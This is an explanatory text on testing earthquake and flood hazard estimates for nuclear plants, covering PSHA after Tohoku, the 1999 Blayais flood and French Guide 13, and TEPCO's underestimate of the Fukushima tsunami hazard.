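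The government's seismologists had estimated a 99% chance of a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off that coast within 30 years. They had divided the plate boundary into segments and assumed that the segments would not break together, but five did, releasing about 150 times as much energy as the expected earthquake. The assumption fitted a pattern seismologists had noticed in 1980, when magnitude 9 earthquakes were known only where young seafloor was sinking quickly, but the 2004 Sumatra earthquake had already shown that the pattern did not always hold.

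Stein and colleagues grouped Tohoku with the earthquakes in Wenchuan, China, in 2008 and Haiti in 2010, both of which struck areas that hazard maps showed as relatively safe. Stein and Friedrich (2014) add Christchurch, New Zealand, where a magnitude 6.3 earthquake in 2011 caused much stronger shaking than was forecast for the next 10,000 years. Robert Geller had already called for Japan to discard its hazard map and the methods behind it. Since 1979, every Japanese earthquake that killed ten or more people had struck where the mapped hazard was relatively low.

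Hanks, Beroza and Toda (2012), in *Have recent earthquakes exposed flaws in or misunderstandings of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis?*, replied that this argument comes from confusing where earthquakes occur with how often the ground at a site shakes beyond a given level. Even when a hazard map is correct, most deadly earthquakes can strike outside the zone it marks as most dangerous. For example, a hypothetical country has 20 zones of equal size. One has a deadly earthquake every 100 years on average, and each of the other 19 has one every 500 years. A correct map shows the first zone as the most dangerous, but 79% of deadly earthquakes strike the other zones because together they make up most of the country. There is about a 10% chance that ten deadly earthquakes in a row would all miss the first zone.

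Vanneste, Seth Stein (the lead critic of 2012) and colleagues (2018) found something similar in *Insights into earthquake hazard map performance from shaking history simulations*. They simulated earthquakes using exactly the assumptions behind a hazard map. The results agreed with the map on average, but individual histories varied widely, and the rare large earthquakes caused shaking far above the mapped level. Iervolino (2013) argues on similar grounds in *Probabilities and Fallacies* that no individual earthquake can validate a hazard map.

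This defence works for the method but not for the Japanese model of earthquake sources. An earthquake that was unlikely under a model is only weak evidence against it, but the Japanese model assumed that the segments could not break together, and it was refuted when they did. A logic tree with even a small weight on a five-segment rupture would not have been. The weak point was the maximum magnitude, and both critics and defenders of PSHA seem to accept this. In *Seismic hazard assessment* (2015), Ross Stein and Mark Stirling describe four workshops for the two groups, where participants put the maximum magnitudes assigned to faults among the least defensible parts of the method.

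### Tests against centuries of written accounts

The critics' other complaint was that governments relied on PSHA without testing it. Mulargia, Stark and Geller (2017), in *Why is Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis (PSHA) still used?*, were still making it five years later. The basic test is simple. If a map shows the shaking with a return period of T years, the fraction of sites that should exceed it at least once in t years is

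p = 1 − e^(−t/T)

On a 475-year map, that is 10% of sites in 50 years and 63% in 475 years.

*Why do seismic hazard models worldwide appear to overpredict historical intensity observations?* (Salditch, Gallahue and colleagues, 2024) collects such tests from five places. Instrument records don't go back far enough for long tests, so the researchers used intensity scales, which grade shaking by its effects on people and buildings and can be applied to old written accounts.

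| Place | Length of record, years | Return period of map, years | Sites that should exceed the map | Sites that did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 162 | 475 | 29% | 6% |
| California | 162 | 2,475 | 6% | 0.6% |
| Japan | 510 | 475 | 66% | 27% |
| Japan | 510 | 2,475 | 19% | 12.5% |
| Nepal | 379 | 475 | 55% | 7% |
| France | 507 | 475 | 66% | 34% |
| Italy | 1,008 | 2,500 | 33% | 3% |

The hazard maps look too high in all five places, including Japan, although the Tohoku earthquake would lead one to expect them to be too low. The individual results are less decisive than they seem, since the 2,687 Californian sites all depend on the same few large earthquakes. But if each map were equally likely to be too high or too low, all five would come out too high only about 3% of the time.

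Salditch and colleagues looked for the cause in the Californian data. Using the median hazard instead of the mean closed about 10% of the gap, and leaving small earthquakes out of the model closed another 10–15%. Allowing for local soil widened the gap slightly. The main cause was the formula that converts acceleration into intensity. It works well for average shaking but gives intensities that are too high when the acceleration is well above the median for the earthquake. Such shaking contributes most to the hazard. Correcting the formula closed 40–70% of the gap in California.

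The researchers reasonably conclude that they have no evidence of a systematic fault in PSHA. However, a 40–70% correction would still leave the 475-year Californian map 7 to 13 percentage points too high. They expect a similar improvement elsewhere but have not shown it.

A map can also show the right pattern of hazard at the wrong overall level. *Assessing how well earthquake hazard maps work* (Stein, Brooks and colleagues, 2017) compared Japan's national map with a uniform one that gives the whole country the same hazard. The uniform map better predicted the fraction of sites where shaking would exceed the mapped level, because the national map's levels were somewhat too high. But the national map's predictions were closer to the strongest shaking at each site. Blurring the national map over distances of up to about 100 km improved it further, which suggests that it has more detail than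 the evidence supports. These results only partly support Geller's proposal to discard the map.

### Tests against instruments

Recordings need no conversion, but the networks are young. Iervolino, Chioccarelli and Cito (2023), in *Testing three seismic hazard models for Italy via multi-site observations*, used 143 stations that operated for up to almost 50 years between 1973 and 2019. They simulated 500,000 fifty-year histories for each of three hazard models to find the range of exceedance counts that each could plausibly produce. The simulations allowed for earthquakes that shake several stations and for the 9% of recordings that stations miss. The table gives the observed number of exceedances of peak acceleration, with the acceptable range in brackets.

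| Return period, years | Italian model, 2004 | Italian model, 2019 | European model, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46 (76–140) | 55 (75–165) | 48 (76–163) |
| 475 | 8 (4–19) | 4 (4–22) | 4 (5–21) |
| 975 | 4 (1–11) | 1 (1–12) | 0 (1–11) |
| 2,475 | 2 (0–5) | 0 (0–6) | 0 (0–5) |

All three models fail at the 50-year return period, with far fewer exceedances observed than predicted. The researchers suggest that the way the models remove aftershocks may be partly responsible, or that some exceedances are still missing from the data. At 475 and 975 years, only the European model fails, by one exceedance in each case. At 2,475 years all three models pass, but a count of zero would also pass, so the test could not have detected an overestimate, however large.

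Dependence between stations also widens the ranges. If the stations were independent, with an average of about 110 exceedances, the 50-year range would be roughly 90 to 130. The models differ by more than 35% at some places, enough to delay a new official map, but 50 years of recordings are barely enough to distinguish them. In *Testing the 2020 European Seismic Hazard Model (ESHM20) against observations from Romania*, Manea, Danciu and colleagues (2025) found exceedance rates consistent with the same European model, but warn that their data cover a short time and few places.

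In the newest study, *Observed ground motions that exceeded design response spectra*, Calderon and Baker (2026) compared 15,111 recordings from 1,706 stations in the western United States with the 2,475-year shaking in the 2023 national model. They found 42 exceedances, all within 50 km of the fault. This raw count can make exceedances look too frequent, because they counted a recording if it exceeded the model at any of 105 vibration periods, which gave each recording many chances to qualify. They also did not know how long each station had been running, so they could not turn the count into a frequency. The recordings do show that such strong shaking is physically possible. Most of the exceedances were more than one standard deviation above the median for their earthquake.

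### Forecasts, hindcasts and nuclear frequencies

Almost all of these tests are hindcasts, which compare a model with earthquakes that predate it. Modellers may have used the same earthquakes to set the model's rates or fit its ground-motion formulas, as Calderon and Baker acknowledge for their data. A paper in *Atti del 42° Convegno Nazionale* (2024), the proceedings of an Italian geophysics conference, calls this a consistency check and reserves the word "validation" for tests on independent data. A model that fits its own data too closely can pass a consistency check but fail validation. Japan, for example, raised the mapped hazard on its east coast after the 2011 Tohoku earthquake, so a test that includes that earthquake would overstate the new map's accuracy.

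The 2004 Italian model comes closest to a true forecast, because a third of the test period came after it. It did no worse than the two later models, whose developers could have used nearly all of the test data. Ross Stein and Stirling report another hindcast, based on recordings and public reports from California, in which each US national model from 1996 to 2014 matched the shaking above 0.1 g better than the one before. This is encouraging, but more of the test data was also available when the later models were developed.

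Passing a test at a return period of 50 or 475 years is weak evidence that a hazard estimate is right at 10,000 years. In the invented logic tree described earlier, the pessimistic branch, which allowed a magnitude 7 earthquake, put the frequency of exceeding 0.2 g only about 25% higher than the optimistic branch did. At 2 g, the frequency was 40 times higher. Counting exceedances of 0.2 g could hardly distinguish the two branches, although the choice between them determines most of the risk to the plant. Such tests can find errors that affect many sites at common levels of shaking, such as inflated earthquake rates or a biased median. They can hardly detect a wrong maximum magnitude, errors in the extremes of the scatter, or any mistake confined to one site.

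Zanetti, Chiffi and Petrini (2023), in *Philosophical aspects of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA)*, note that experts' weights are used in place of the missing validation. The estimates can then depend heavily on modelling choices, as they did in Australia. *Reflections on the NSHA18* (Allen, Griffin and colleagues, 2020) reports that the country's 2018 model gave 475-year accelerations 72% lower on average than those in the building code. Part of the drop came from correcting old magnitudes, some of which were too high by half a unit or more. The code committee kept the code's existing accelerations and added a minimum of 0.08 g. Australia has too few strong earthquakes for a count of exceedances to show soon which values are more accurate.

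### Nuclear plants shaken beyond their design

Several plants have experienced shaking at or above a design level. The table gives acceleration in gal. One gal is one centimetre per second squared, so 980 gal is 1 g. Most of the figures come from *Nuclear Power Plants and Earthquakes*, a summary by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body. The Shika comparison comes from The Asia Business Daily's *Japanese Noto Nuclear Power Plant Transformer Failure, Radiation Meter Also Stops*.

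| Plant and earthquake | Recorded, gal | Design level, gal | Effect of the shaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onagawa, 2005, magnitude 7.2 | about 250 | 250 (lower), 350–400 (upper) | No damage to major parts |
| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, 2007, magnitude 6.8 | 332–680 | 170–270 (lower), 450 (upper) | Many minor faults, but shutdown and cooling worked |
| Fukushima Daiichi, March 2011, magnitude 9.0 | up to 550 | 441–489 | Reactors shut down and emergency generators started |
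| North Anna, Virginia, August 2011, magnitude 5.8 | 255 | 176 | No functional damage |
| Shika, 2024, magnitude 7.6 | 957 | 918 | Transformers leaked oil |

Older Japanese plants had two earthquake design levels. The lower was for the largest earthquake engineers could reasonably expect, and the upper was for the largest they could conceive of, usually including a magnitude 6.5 directly under the reactor. A 2006 rule replaced both with a single level. Shaking at the Onagawa plant reached only the lower level in 2005. In 2011 the plant recorded 567 gal, which was above the original upper level but just below the 580 gal its owner had used to check one of the reactors after the 2005 earthquake.

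Designers based these levels on a chosen earthquake, not a target frequency, so an exceedance does not contradict any hazard curve. But the record can be used to test whether the levels had a one-in-10,000 chance of being exceeded each year. Leaving out Onagawa, four separate earthquakes exceeded a plant's upper or only design level, at least in part, between 2005 and 2024. If the annual chance had been one in 10,000 at each of 190 independent sites, the average would be 0.38 exceedances in 20 years, and the chance of four or more would be about one in 1,600. The Jeffreys mean is 4.5/3,800, or about one exceedance in 840 years per site. This overstates the rate for most plants, because three of the four earthquakes were in Japan and the 20-year period was chosen with the earthquakes already known. Even so, these old design levels were clearly not all one-in-10,000-year levels.

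The hazard estimate for Kashiwazaki-Kariwa was too low, but the plant did not fail in the earthquake. Its owner, TEPCO, raised the design level for the four older reactors to 2,280 gal, more than five times the previous upper level, and no reactor restarted until 2009. The emergency generators at Fukushima Daiichi also withstood an earthquake, running until the tsunami flooded them.

A plant's survival is weak evidence about its fragility curve. Reactors were operating at three of the four plants, and all three survived, but with so few cases the 95% upper bound on the chance of failure is still 63%. Engineers' confidence that plants can withstand more than their design level has to come mainly from calculations and equipment tests.

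Whether the shaking at Shika exceeded the plant's design level depends on which figures one compares. The World Nuclear Association compares a peak acceleration of 399 gal in the basement with a design level of 1,000 gal. But the 1,000 gal figure was newer and still under review by the regulator, according to Arab News Japan, and the shaking partly exceeded the level that the previous regulator had accepted. The figures of 957 and 918 gal describe how strongly the shaking would affect particular structures or equipment, which can vibrate more than the floor they stand on.

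The owner, Hokuriku Electric, had also assumed that the offshore faults could rupture along 96 km, but they ruptured along about 150 km. As at Tohoku, faults moved together along a greater length than the model allowed. This was an error in the hazard model whether or not the shaking exceeded 1,000 gal.

The damage was mostly outside the reactor buildings. Kamisawa's *The 2024 Noto Peninsula Earthquake and Shika Nuclear Power Plant*, written for a citizens' group critical of nuclear power, reports that about 24,000 litres of oil leaked from two transformers, three of the five power lines were unavailable, and a pump cooling the spent fuel stopped for about 40 minutes. Hokuriku Electric Power (2024) found the reactor buildings and the equipment inside them sound, but found damage to parts of one turbine-generator. Both reactors had been shut since 2011, so their fuel gave off little heat and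 the operators had hours to restore cooling. A reactor at full power would have had to shut down and cool its core with some of its outside power lines already lost.

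## The 1999 flood at Blayais and the new French flood rules

The Blayais nuclear plant in south-west France flooded on the night of 27 December 1999, when a storm drove waves over its dykes. The rule used to calculate the plant's flood level added the tide to the storm surge, which is the rise in sea level caused by wind and low air pressure. It left out the waves that the same wind raises on the estuary. French experts then spent more than a decade rewriting the rule.

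### The night of 27 December

Blayais has four pressurized-water reactors on marshy ground beside the Gironde estuary, 50 km north-west of Bordeaux. Vial and Rebour (2007) reconstruct the flood for IRSN, the French nuclear safety institute, in *Results of the Reassessment of the Protection of French Nuclear Power Plants*. The plant's platform stood 4.5 m above the standard French sea level. The dyke around it rose to 5.2 m along the estuary and 4.75 m on the other sides.

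The storm brought winds of 180 to 200 km/h and air pressure below 985 hectopascals. The sea rises about a centimetre for each hectopascal of lost pressure, so the low pressure added nearly 30 cm to the surge, and the wind added more. SPC GAD, the regional flood-forecasting service, lists a flood mark from that night at 4.85 m near the town of Blaye, about 15 km upstream, and another half a kilometre away at 4.70 m.

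These heights include tide and surge. If the water at the plant was about as high, it stayed 35 to 50 cm below the top of the estuary dyke. But the wind also raised waves 1.5 to 2 m high. A wave's crest rises above the surrounding water by roughly half the wave's height, so the crests would have reached about 5.5 to 5.9 m, well above the dyke. *Renforcement de la protection contre l'inondation du front de Gironde*, by EDF's researchers, also gives wind waves a key role in the flood.

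Waves began washing over the dyke at about 9:30 pm, mostly at its northern end, in front of Units 1 and 2. More water came in from the flooded marsh along an access road and stood about 30 cm deep at the north-west corner. In all, about 100,000 cubic metres of water spread around the two units. Fallen trees and flooded roads cut off the site until about 2 am.

The water entered the trenches for cables and steam pipes through covers that were not watertight, then flowed into underground galleries. It burst through a fire door into Unit 1's electrical building, spread to Unit 2's, and reached the basements of both fuel buildings through wall openings for pipes and cables.

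| Unit | State before the storm | Safety equipment lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full power | Two of four service-water pumps, all low-pressure injection and containment-spray pumps |
| 2 | Full power | All low-pressure injection and containment-spray pumps |
| 3 | Preparing to restart after refuelling | None, though some water entered a service-water gallery |
| 4 | Full power | None, though some water entered a service-water gallery |

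The service-water pumps carry heat from the plant's cooling systems to the estuary. One of the four is enough, so Unit 1 could still cool its reactor with the two that stayed dry. The injection and spray pumps are mainly for a LOCA, and no pipe broke that night. If one had, neither unit would have had the pumps meant to deal with it. A PSA normally assigns a small probability to losing all the injection and spray pumps in one unit, and the flood disabled them in two units at once.

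Two of the four units shut down, and the event was a level 2 on the seven-level international scale of nuclear incidents, according to EPTA's *Monitoring safety and security in nuclear installations*.

### What EDF knew about the dykes

The original designers had set the platform at 4.5 m, based on a high tide plus a rise in water level caused by weather. A Basic Safety Rule of 1984 then required plants to assume the highest theoretical tide plus a surge with a return period of 1,000 years, and EDF built the dyke after reviewing the plant against this rule. For estuaries, the rule also covered river floods and dam failures. ASNR, which replaced IRSN and the regulator ASN in 2025, lists the rule's three combinations of flood causes for estuary plants, and none includes waves.

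In the late 1990s EDF found that the dyke was still too low. It planned to raise every stretch by 50 cm, to bring the estuary side to 5.70 m, but scheduled the work for 2002 and kept the reactors running in the meantime. A 5.70 m dyke would have stopped many of the storm's waves, though probably not the highest. ASN inspectors had looked at external hazards, including flooding, on 10 November 1999, less than seven weeks before the storm.

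### One storm, two causes of flooding

The experts who discussed the 1984 rule thought that French records were too short to estimate anything rarer than one in 1,000 a year. They relied on combining an extreme surge with the highest tide to make the flood level rarer than that, since the two seldom coincide, but nobody calculated how much rarer.

An invented site shows how the calculation works. High tide reaches 3.0 m on 5% of occasions, 2.5 m on 45% and 2.0 m on the other 50%. The surge at high tide exceeds 2.0 m once in 1,000 years, 2.5 m once in 10,000 and 3.0 m once in 100,000. The rule gives a flood level of 3.0 + 2.0 = 5.0 m. Tides depend on the moon and sun and have nothing to do with the weather, so the analyst can multiply and add:

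0.05 × 10⁻³ + 0.45 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.5 × 10⁻⁵ = 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ a year

The sea therefore exceeds 5.0 m once in 10,000 years, ten times less often than the surge exceeds 2.0 m.

Now add waves that exceed their own 100-year height. A year has about 705 high tides, so if each episode covers one high tide, such waves occur at 0.01/705, or 0.0014%, of them. If waves were as independent of the surge as tides are, the frequency of both together would be

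10⁻⁴ × 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ = 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ a year

or once in 700 million years, and a designer could ignore the combination. But a storm strong enough to produce the surge also raises waves. The answer then depends on how many of the storms that push the sea above 5.0 m also raise 100-year waves.

| Share of those storms with 100-year waves | Frequency of both together, per year |
|---|---|
| 0.0014% (independent) | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
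| 10% | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 50% | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 100% | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |

If the share is 50%, the combination is about 35,000 times more frequent than it would be if the events were independent. Analysts rarely have enough extreme storms on record to measure this share, but even a poor guess is far better than assuming independence.

In the reassessment after the flood, experts chose which hazards to combine mainly by whether the hazards were related. On the coast, EDF had to add 100-year waves to the full design flood level, because the same storm causes both. On rivers, where floods and gales are largely unrelated, it had to add such waves only to the 1,000-year flood, without the safety margin. Vial and Rebour note that the experts relied on judgment and gave the combinations no probabilities.

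### From five causes of flooding to eleven reference situations

The 1984 rule covered river floods, dam failures, tides, storm surges and tsunamis. The reassessment added eight causes, including waves, heavy rain, rising groundwater and burst cooling pipes, and combined the 13 causes into 21 hazards. A working group of regulators, plant operators and flood specialists then developed a permanent replacement for the rule. ASN published it in 2013 as Guide 13, which has eleven reference situations.

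| Sites | Situation | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| All | Local rain | 100-year rain, plus an hour of such rain with the drains blocked |
| All | Flood from a small catchment | 10,000-year peak flow |
| All | Broken tanks, pipes or canal banks | Worst single break, plus breaks with a common cause such as an earthquake |
| All | Wave in a canal after pumps or gates stop | Worst starting level and flow |
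| All | Rising groundwater | A high starting level plus the worst trigger, or the 100-year level |
| River | Flood from a large catchment | 1,000-year flow plus 15% |
| River | Dam failure | Failure of the dam that is worst for the site |
| River | Wind waves | 100-year wind on a 1,000-year flood |
| Coast | High sea level | Highest tide, 1,000-year surge, a margin for outlying surges and sea-level rise |
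| Coast | Waves | 100-year waves on that sea level |
| Coast | Seiche, a slow oscillation in a harbour or channel | Yearly seiche height added to the sea level, where the risk exists |

For an estuary such as the Gironde, the analyst combines the coastal sea level and waves at the mouth with a 100-year local wind and an average river flow, then runs them through a computer model of the whole estuary. River floods and dam failures need separate calculations with suitable tides.

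For most statistical estimates, the guide uses the upper end of a confidence interval, usually a 70% one. If the interval is accurate, there is a 15% chance that the true value is higher. The interval covers only the error from having a short record. Experts choose the statistical model using their best judgment, and in most cases they add no separate margin for that choice.

According to IRSN's *Guide pour la protection des installations nucléaires de base contre les inondations* (2012), the working group aimed for an exceedance frequency of about one in 10,000 a year for each situation, including uncertainties. *Un nouveau guide sur la protection des installations nucléaires contre l'inondation* (2014) adds that local rain needed its own approach to meet this target, which is why the rain scenario assumes blocked drains.

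The target is a guide to judgment, and most of the requirements have no calculated frequency. It also applies to each reference situation separately. A coastal site has eight, so if each were exactly on target and no two were exceeded together, flooding would exceed one of them about eight times in 10,000 years. That would not necessarily damage the core, because the plant has other defences behind the dyke.

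The guide does not define a separate flood situation for tsunamis on the Atlantic, Channel and North Sea coasts. It cites about fifteen uncertain reports of tsunamis there since the eighteenth century, none with more than minor damage, and finds no nearby geological structure that could cause a major tsunami. The surge and wave levels are supposed to cover the risk. Mediterranean sites would need a separate study.

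### Surges that do not fit the curve

The 1,000-year surge is the least certain number in the coastal calculation. To estimate it, analysts usually fit a curve to all the surges above some threshold at a tide gauge and extend the curve. At several French gauges, however, the largest surge is an outlier, far above the curve that fits the others.

Take an invented gauge where a surge exceeds 0.5 m about once a year. Two possible curves for the height in metres that the surge exceeds once in T years are

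A: 0.5 + 0.2 × ln(T)

B: 0.5 + 2 × (T^0.1 − 1)

| Return period, years | Surge on curve A | Surge on curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.96 m | 1.02 m |
| 50 | 1.28 m | 1.46 m |
| 1,000 | 1.88 m | 2.49 m |
| 10,000 | 2.34 m | 3.52 m |

Fifty years of measurements could hardly distinguish curve A from curve B, but the two differ by more than a metre at a return period of 10,000 years. A surge of 2.5 m has a return period of about 22,000 years on curve A and 1,000 years on curve B. An analyst who prefers curve A can dismiss such a surge as extraordinary bad luck if the gauge records one, and has no reason to suspect that the curve is wrong if it doesn't.

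Regional pooling uses outliers from other gauges. The analyst divides each gauge's surges by a typical surge for that place, fits one curve to the combined results, and multiplies it by the typical surge at the plant. If 20 similar gauges have each run for 50 years and their surges are independent, the chance that at least one has recorded a 2.5 m surge is 4% on curve A and 62% on curve B. A single outlier anywhere in the region is therefore evidence for curve B, and it raises the estimate even at a plant whose own gauge has never recorded one.

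Gauges hit by the same storm are not independent, so the pooled record contains less information than 1,000 separate years would. Pooling also assumes that surges, once rescaled, follow the same curve everywhere. Historical accounts can lengthen the record. If a port has records of every flood over its quay since 1800, the analyst can combine them with the gauge data, as with evidence from river sediments.

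ASN requires operators to include historical surges. It considers the usual single-gauge curves inadequate for outliers and adds a metre to the reference sea level when an operator uses those curves. An operator can avoid the extra metre with a regional analysis, but must show that the model fits the outliers at several gauges. Since operators save money by not building dykes a metre higher, the regulator has good reason to check that analysis closely.

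The safety the extra metre adds depends on the true surge curve, which is unknown. Adding the metre to curve A's 1,000-year surge gives 2.88 m, which has a return period of about 150,000 years if curve A is right and 2,500 years if curve B is. In the second case, the plant would rely on the surge not coinciding with the highest tides to meet the one-in-10,000 target.

### What the plants changed

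EDF sealed the underground parts of the buildings that hold safety equipment at all 19 French nuclear power sites. The reassessment found that high water could reach the main platform at ten sites, where EDF added or strengthened dykes, walls and other barriers. Storms or floods could cut outside power at nine sites and access roads at eight. All but two coastal sites now have a flood warning system, which should give operators time to close openings, fill fuel tanks, install pumps and shut down the reactors.

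These measures depend on people following the procedures. ASN's inspectors later found that most sites had followed their instructions during real flood alerts, but Tricastin and Saint-Alban could not produce the completed paperwork for their latest alert.

At Blayais, ASN's *Décision n° 2019-DC-0679 de l’Autorité de sûreté nucléaire du 8 octobre 2019* (2019) required protection against ocean waves, local wind waves and waves on the flooded marsh. EDF must also patrol the dykes every three months, survey their height every year and forecast the water level with linked weather and estuary models. The decision still sets the basic sea level at the highest tide plus the 1,000-year surge and does not mention the extra metre. An operator may depart from Guide 13's recommendations at a safety review if it explains why.

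The next review set a new maximum water level that allows for sea-level rise, as described in EDF's file for a 2025 public inquiry, *Enquête Publique du réacteur n° 1 de Blayais*. By February 2025 EDF had raised the 3 km dyke around the site and was raising about 1 km of the wave wall along the estuary. It was also adding raised thresholds and removable barriers on the platform.

EDF has also begun to include high sea levels in its PSAs for reactors of this type. According to the file, earthquakes and fires in the electrical building are the external and internal hazards that contribute most to the risk of a core melt. The low ranking of coastal floods depends on the new barriers and on how often the sea is expected to rise above them, based on EDF's surge curve.

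## How the tsunami hazard at Fukushima was underestimated

On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded the ground around four of the six reactors at Fukushima Daiichi to a depth of 4 to 5 m. TEPCO, the plant's owner, had calculated that the sea would stay about 4 m below ground level there. In 2008, its engineers had also calculated that an earthquake left out of the standard design method could raise the water well above ground level.

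### The estimates in order

The site was once a bluff about 30 m high. *The Fukushima accident was preventable* (Synolakis and Kânoğlu, 2015) describes how TEPCO dug it down to 10 m for Units 1 to 4 and 13 m for Units 5 and 6, partly to make it easier to bring in equipment and pump seawater. TEPCO measures these heights from a local reference level, 0.74 m below mean sea level in Tokyo Bay. The seawater pumps, which carried away the reactors' heat, stood on a shelf at 4 m.

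According to a court judgment in a damages suit, published by Japan's science ministry, MEXT (2026), engineers did not yet routinely simulate tsunamis when TEPCO applied for its licences between 1966 and 1972. TEPCO instead based the original design on the highest water level that the 1960 Chilean tsunami had reached at the port of Onahama, 3.122 m. In 1994 it reported a simulated height of 3.5 m, according to the Japan Disasters Digital Archive's *Nuclear industry ignored threat of tsunami on eve of 3/11*.

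Government agencies soon produced higher figures. In 1997 four of them took the largest known earthquake in each region of the Pacific coast and simulated it at different positions along that region. They calculated tsunami heights of 6.4 m and 6.8 m for the two towns that share the plant, but warned that the method was too rough to apply to individual sites. A 1999 government map showed an 8 m tsunami covering almost the whole site of Units 1 to 4 with at least 2 to 3 m of water, though it was based on a coarse 100 m grid and left out breakwaters.

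In February 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a standard method for assessing tsunami hazards at nuclear plants. TEPCO applied it to Fukushima Daiichi and reported a maximum tsunami height of 5.7 m to the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA). Acton and Hibbs found in *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (2012) that NISA neither reviewed the analysis nor updated the plant's licence.

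| Date | Basis of the estimate | Height, m |
|---|---|---|
| 1966–72 | Water level at Onahama in 1960 | 3.1 |
| 1994 | TEPCO simulation | 3.5 |
| 1997 | Largest known regional earthquake, moved along the coast | 6.4–6.8 |
| 2002 | Civil engineers' method | 5.4–5.7 |
| 2008 | Government earthquake forecast | 8.4–10.2 near the shore, 15.7 on land |
| 2008 | Model of the 869 Jogan earthquake | 8.7–9.2 |
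| 2009 | Civil engineers' method with new seabed and tide data | 5.4–6.1 |
| 2011 | Reconstruction of the actual tsunami | 13.1 near the shore, mostly 14–15 on land |

### The government's 2002 forecast

In July 2002 the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, a government body, published a forecast of "tsunami earthquakes" along the Japan Trench, where the Pacific plate sinks beneath Japan. In these earthquakes the fault slips so slowly that people may feel little shaking before a large tsunami arrives. The forecasters counted three in 400 years, in 1611, 1677 and 1896. The 1896 tsunami killed 22,000 people.

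Each such earthquake breaks about 200 km of the trench, and the zone is about 800 km long. If they are equally likely anywhere in the zone, the frequency for a particular 200 km stretch, such as the one off Fukushima, is

3/400 × 200/800 = 1/533 a year

The forecast rounded this to once in 530 years, or a 6% chance in 30 years and 9% in 50.

There was no record of a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima. The forecasters treated the trench as one zone because they did not know where the earthquakes of 1611 and 1677 had occurred. According to the minutes quoted in the judgment, some members thought the 1611 earthquake might have struck off the Kuril Islands and the 1677 one close to land. One feared that leaving out doubtful earthquakes would lower the probability too much for the forecast to serve as a warning. The president of the Seismological Society of Japan objected in writing that the forecast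 was far more uncertain than those for other regions. In 2003 the Headquarters graded the forecast's reliability C, the second-lowest of four grades, for both location and probability.

Doubts about the count change the estimated frequency only modestly, and they mattered much less than whether such an earthquake could happen off Fukushima at all. If only the 1896 earthquake belongs in the count, the Jeffreys mean for the whole trench is 1.5/400 a year. A quarter of that is 9.4 × 10⁻⁴, or about once in 1,070 years. This is half the forecast's rate but still more than nine times the usual nuclear benchmark of one in 10,000 a year.

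### The weight on a source off Fukushima

The Japan Society of Civil Engineers' 2002 method gave that possibility no weight. The society then began work on a probabilistic method, using a logic tree whose weights came from a survey. In 2004 it surveyed 36 committee members and outside experts, and 35 replied. One question was whether tsunami earthquakes could occur along the whole trench or only in the northern and southern zones that had already had them.

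The society counted each seismologist's answer four times. The table multiplies each possible weight on the whole-trench branch by the forecast's rate of 1/533.

| Source of the weight | Weight on whole trench | Tsunami earthquakes off Fukushima, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 design method | 0 | 0 |
| All respondents equally | 0.40 | 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Seismologists counted four times | 0.50 | 9.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
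| Seismologists only | 0.65 | 1.2 × 10⁻³ |

The seismologists considered it more likely than not that such an earthquake could strike there. The mean frequency would have been one in 10,000 a year or lower only if the experts had put the weight at about 5% or less. The median frequency, by contrast, is zero at a weight of 40% and one in 533 a year at 65%.

TEPCO applied the new method to Fukushima and presented the results at a conference in July 2006. *Development of a Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Analysis in Japan* acknowledges in its abstract that a tsunami might exceed the design height. Reuters, in a report carried by the Mail & Guardian, said the study found a roughly 10% chance in 50 years of a tsunami that would test or overrun the plant's defences, on the most conservative assumptions. That is about once in 475 years. The 10% figure is close to the forecast's 9% for a single stretch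 of trench, as one would expect if the most conservative branch allowed a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima.

TEPCO described this as a trial of a method still under development and did not change the design height. A tsunami slightly above 5.7 m would have threatened the pumps without reaching the reactor buildings. The pump motors stood at 5.6 m, and tests had shown that they would fail about a minute after the water reached them.

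### The 2008 calculations and the Jogan tsunami

A 2006 revision of the safety guidelines mentioned tsunamis explicitly for the first time, and NISA told utilities to recheck their plants. Between April and October 2008, TEPCO simulated the forecast earthquake off Fukushima. In the simulation, the water was 8.4 to 10.2 m high near the shore and ran up to 15.7 m at the southern end of the site, almost 6 m above the ground around Units 1 to 4. TEPCO's managers asked the civil engineers' society to study the earthquake source and did not order new defences in the meantime.

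Later that year TEPCO received a draft paper on the Jogan tsunami of 869 from the seismologist Kenji Satake. TEPCO simulated a tsunami using Satake's fault model and got heights of 8.7 to 9.2 m. TEPCO's *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources* (2011) emphasises the published paper's conclusion that the fault model needed more surveys. TEPCO referred this question to the society too. Between November 2009 and March 2010, it also searched the Fukushima coast for sand left by past tsunamis.

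TEPCO reported no tsunami deposits in the south of Fukushima Prefecture. According to Synolakis and Kânoğlu, it found deposits north of the plant, at heights of 0.5 m and 4 m, but dismissed them as inconsequential. The lack of deposits in the south was weak evidence against past tsunamis there, because a tsunami could not have left a layer on top of a 30 m bluff, and tsunami deposits often do not survive. A 2001 paper had already estimated that the Jogan tsunami was about 8 m high at Soma, 40 km north of the plant, according to the Associated Press' *Nuclear plant downplayed tsunami risk*.

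The sand layers on the Sendai plain also implied a rate of about one large tsunami every 900 years. The forecast, which relied on written records of different earthquakes, gave a similar rate. Both sources had serious gaps, but each implied a frequency about ten times the one-in-10,000 benchmark.

TEPCO instead repeated the 2002 method with new data and calculated a maximum tsunami height of 6.1 m. At a symposium in November 2010, it said that it had "assessed and confirmed the safety of the nuclear plants" by that method. On 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami, it gave NISA a three-page briefing on the tsunami studies and promised a fuller assessment in seven months, as the Associated Press (2012) reported.

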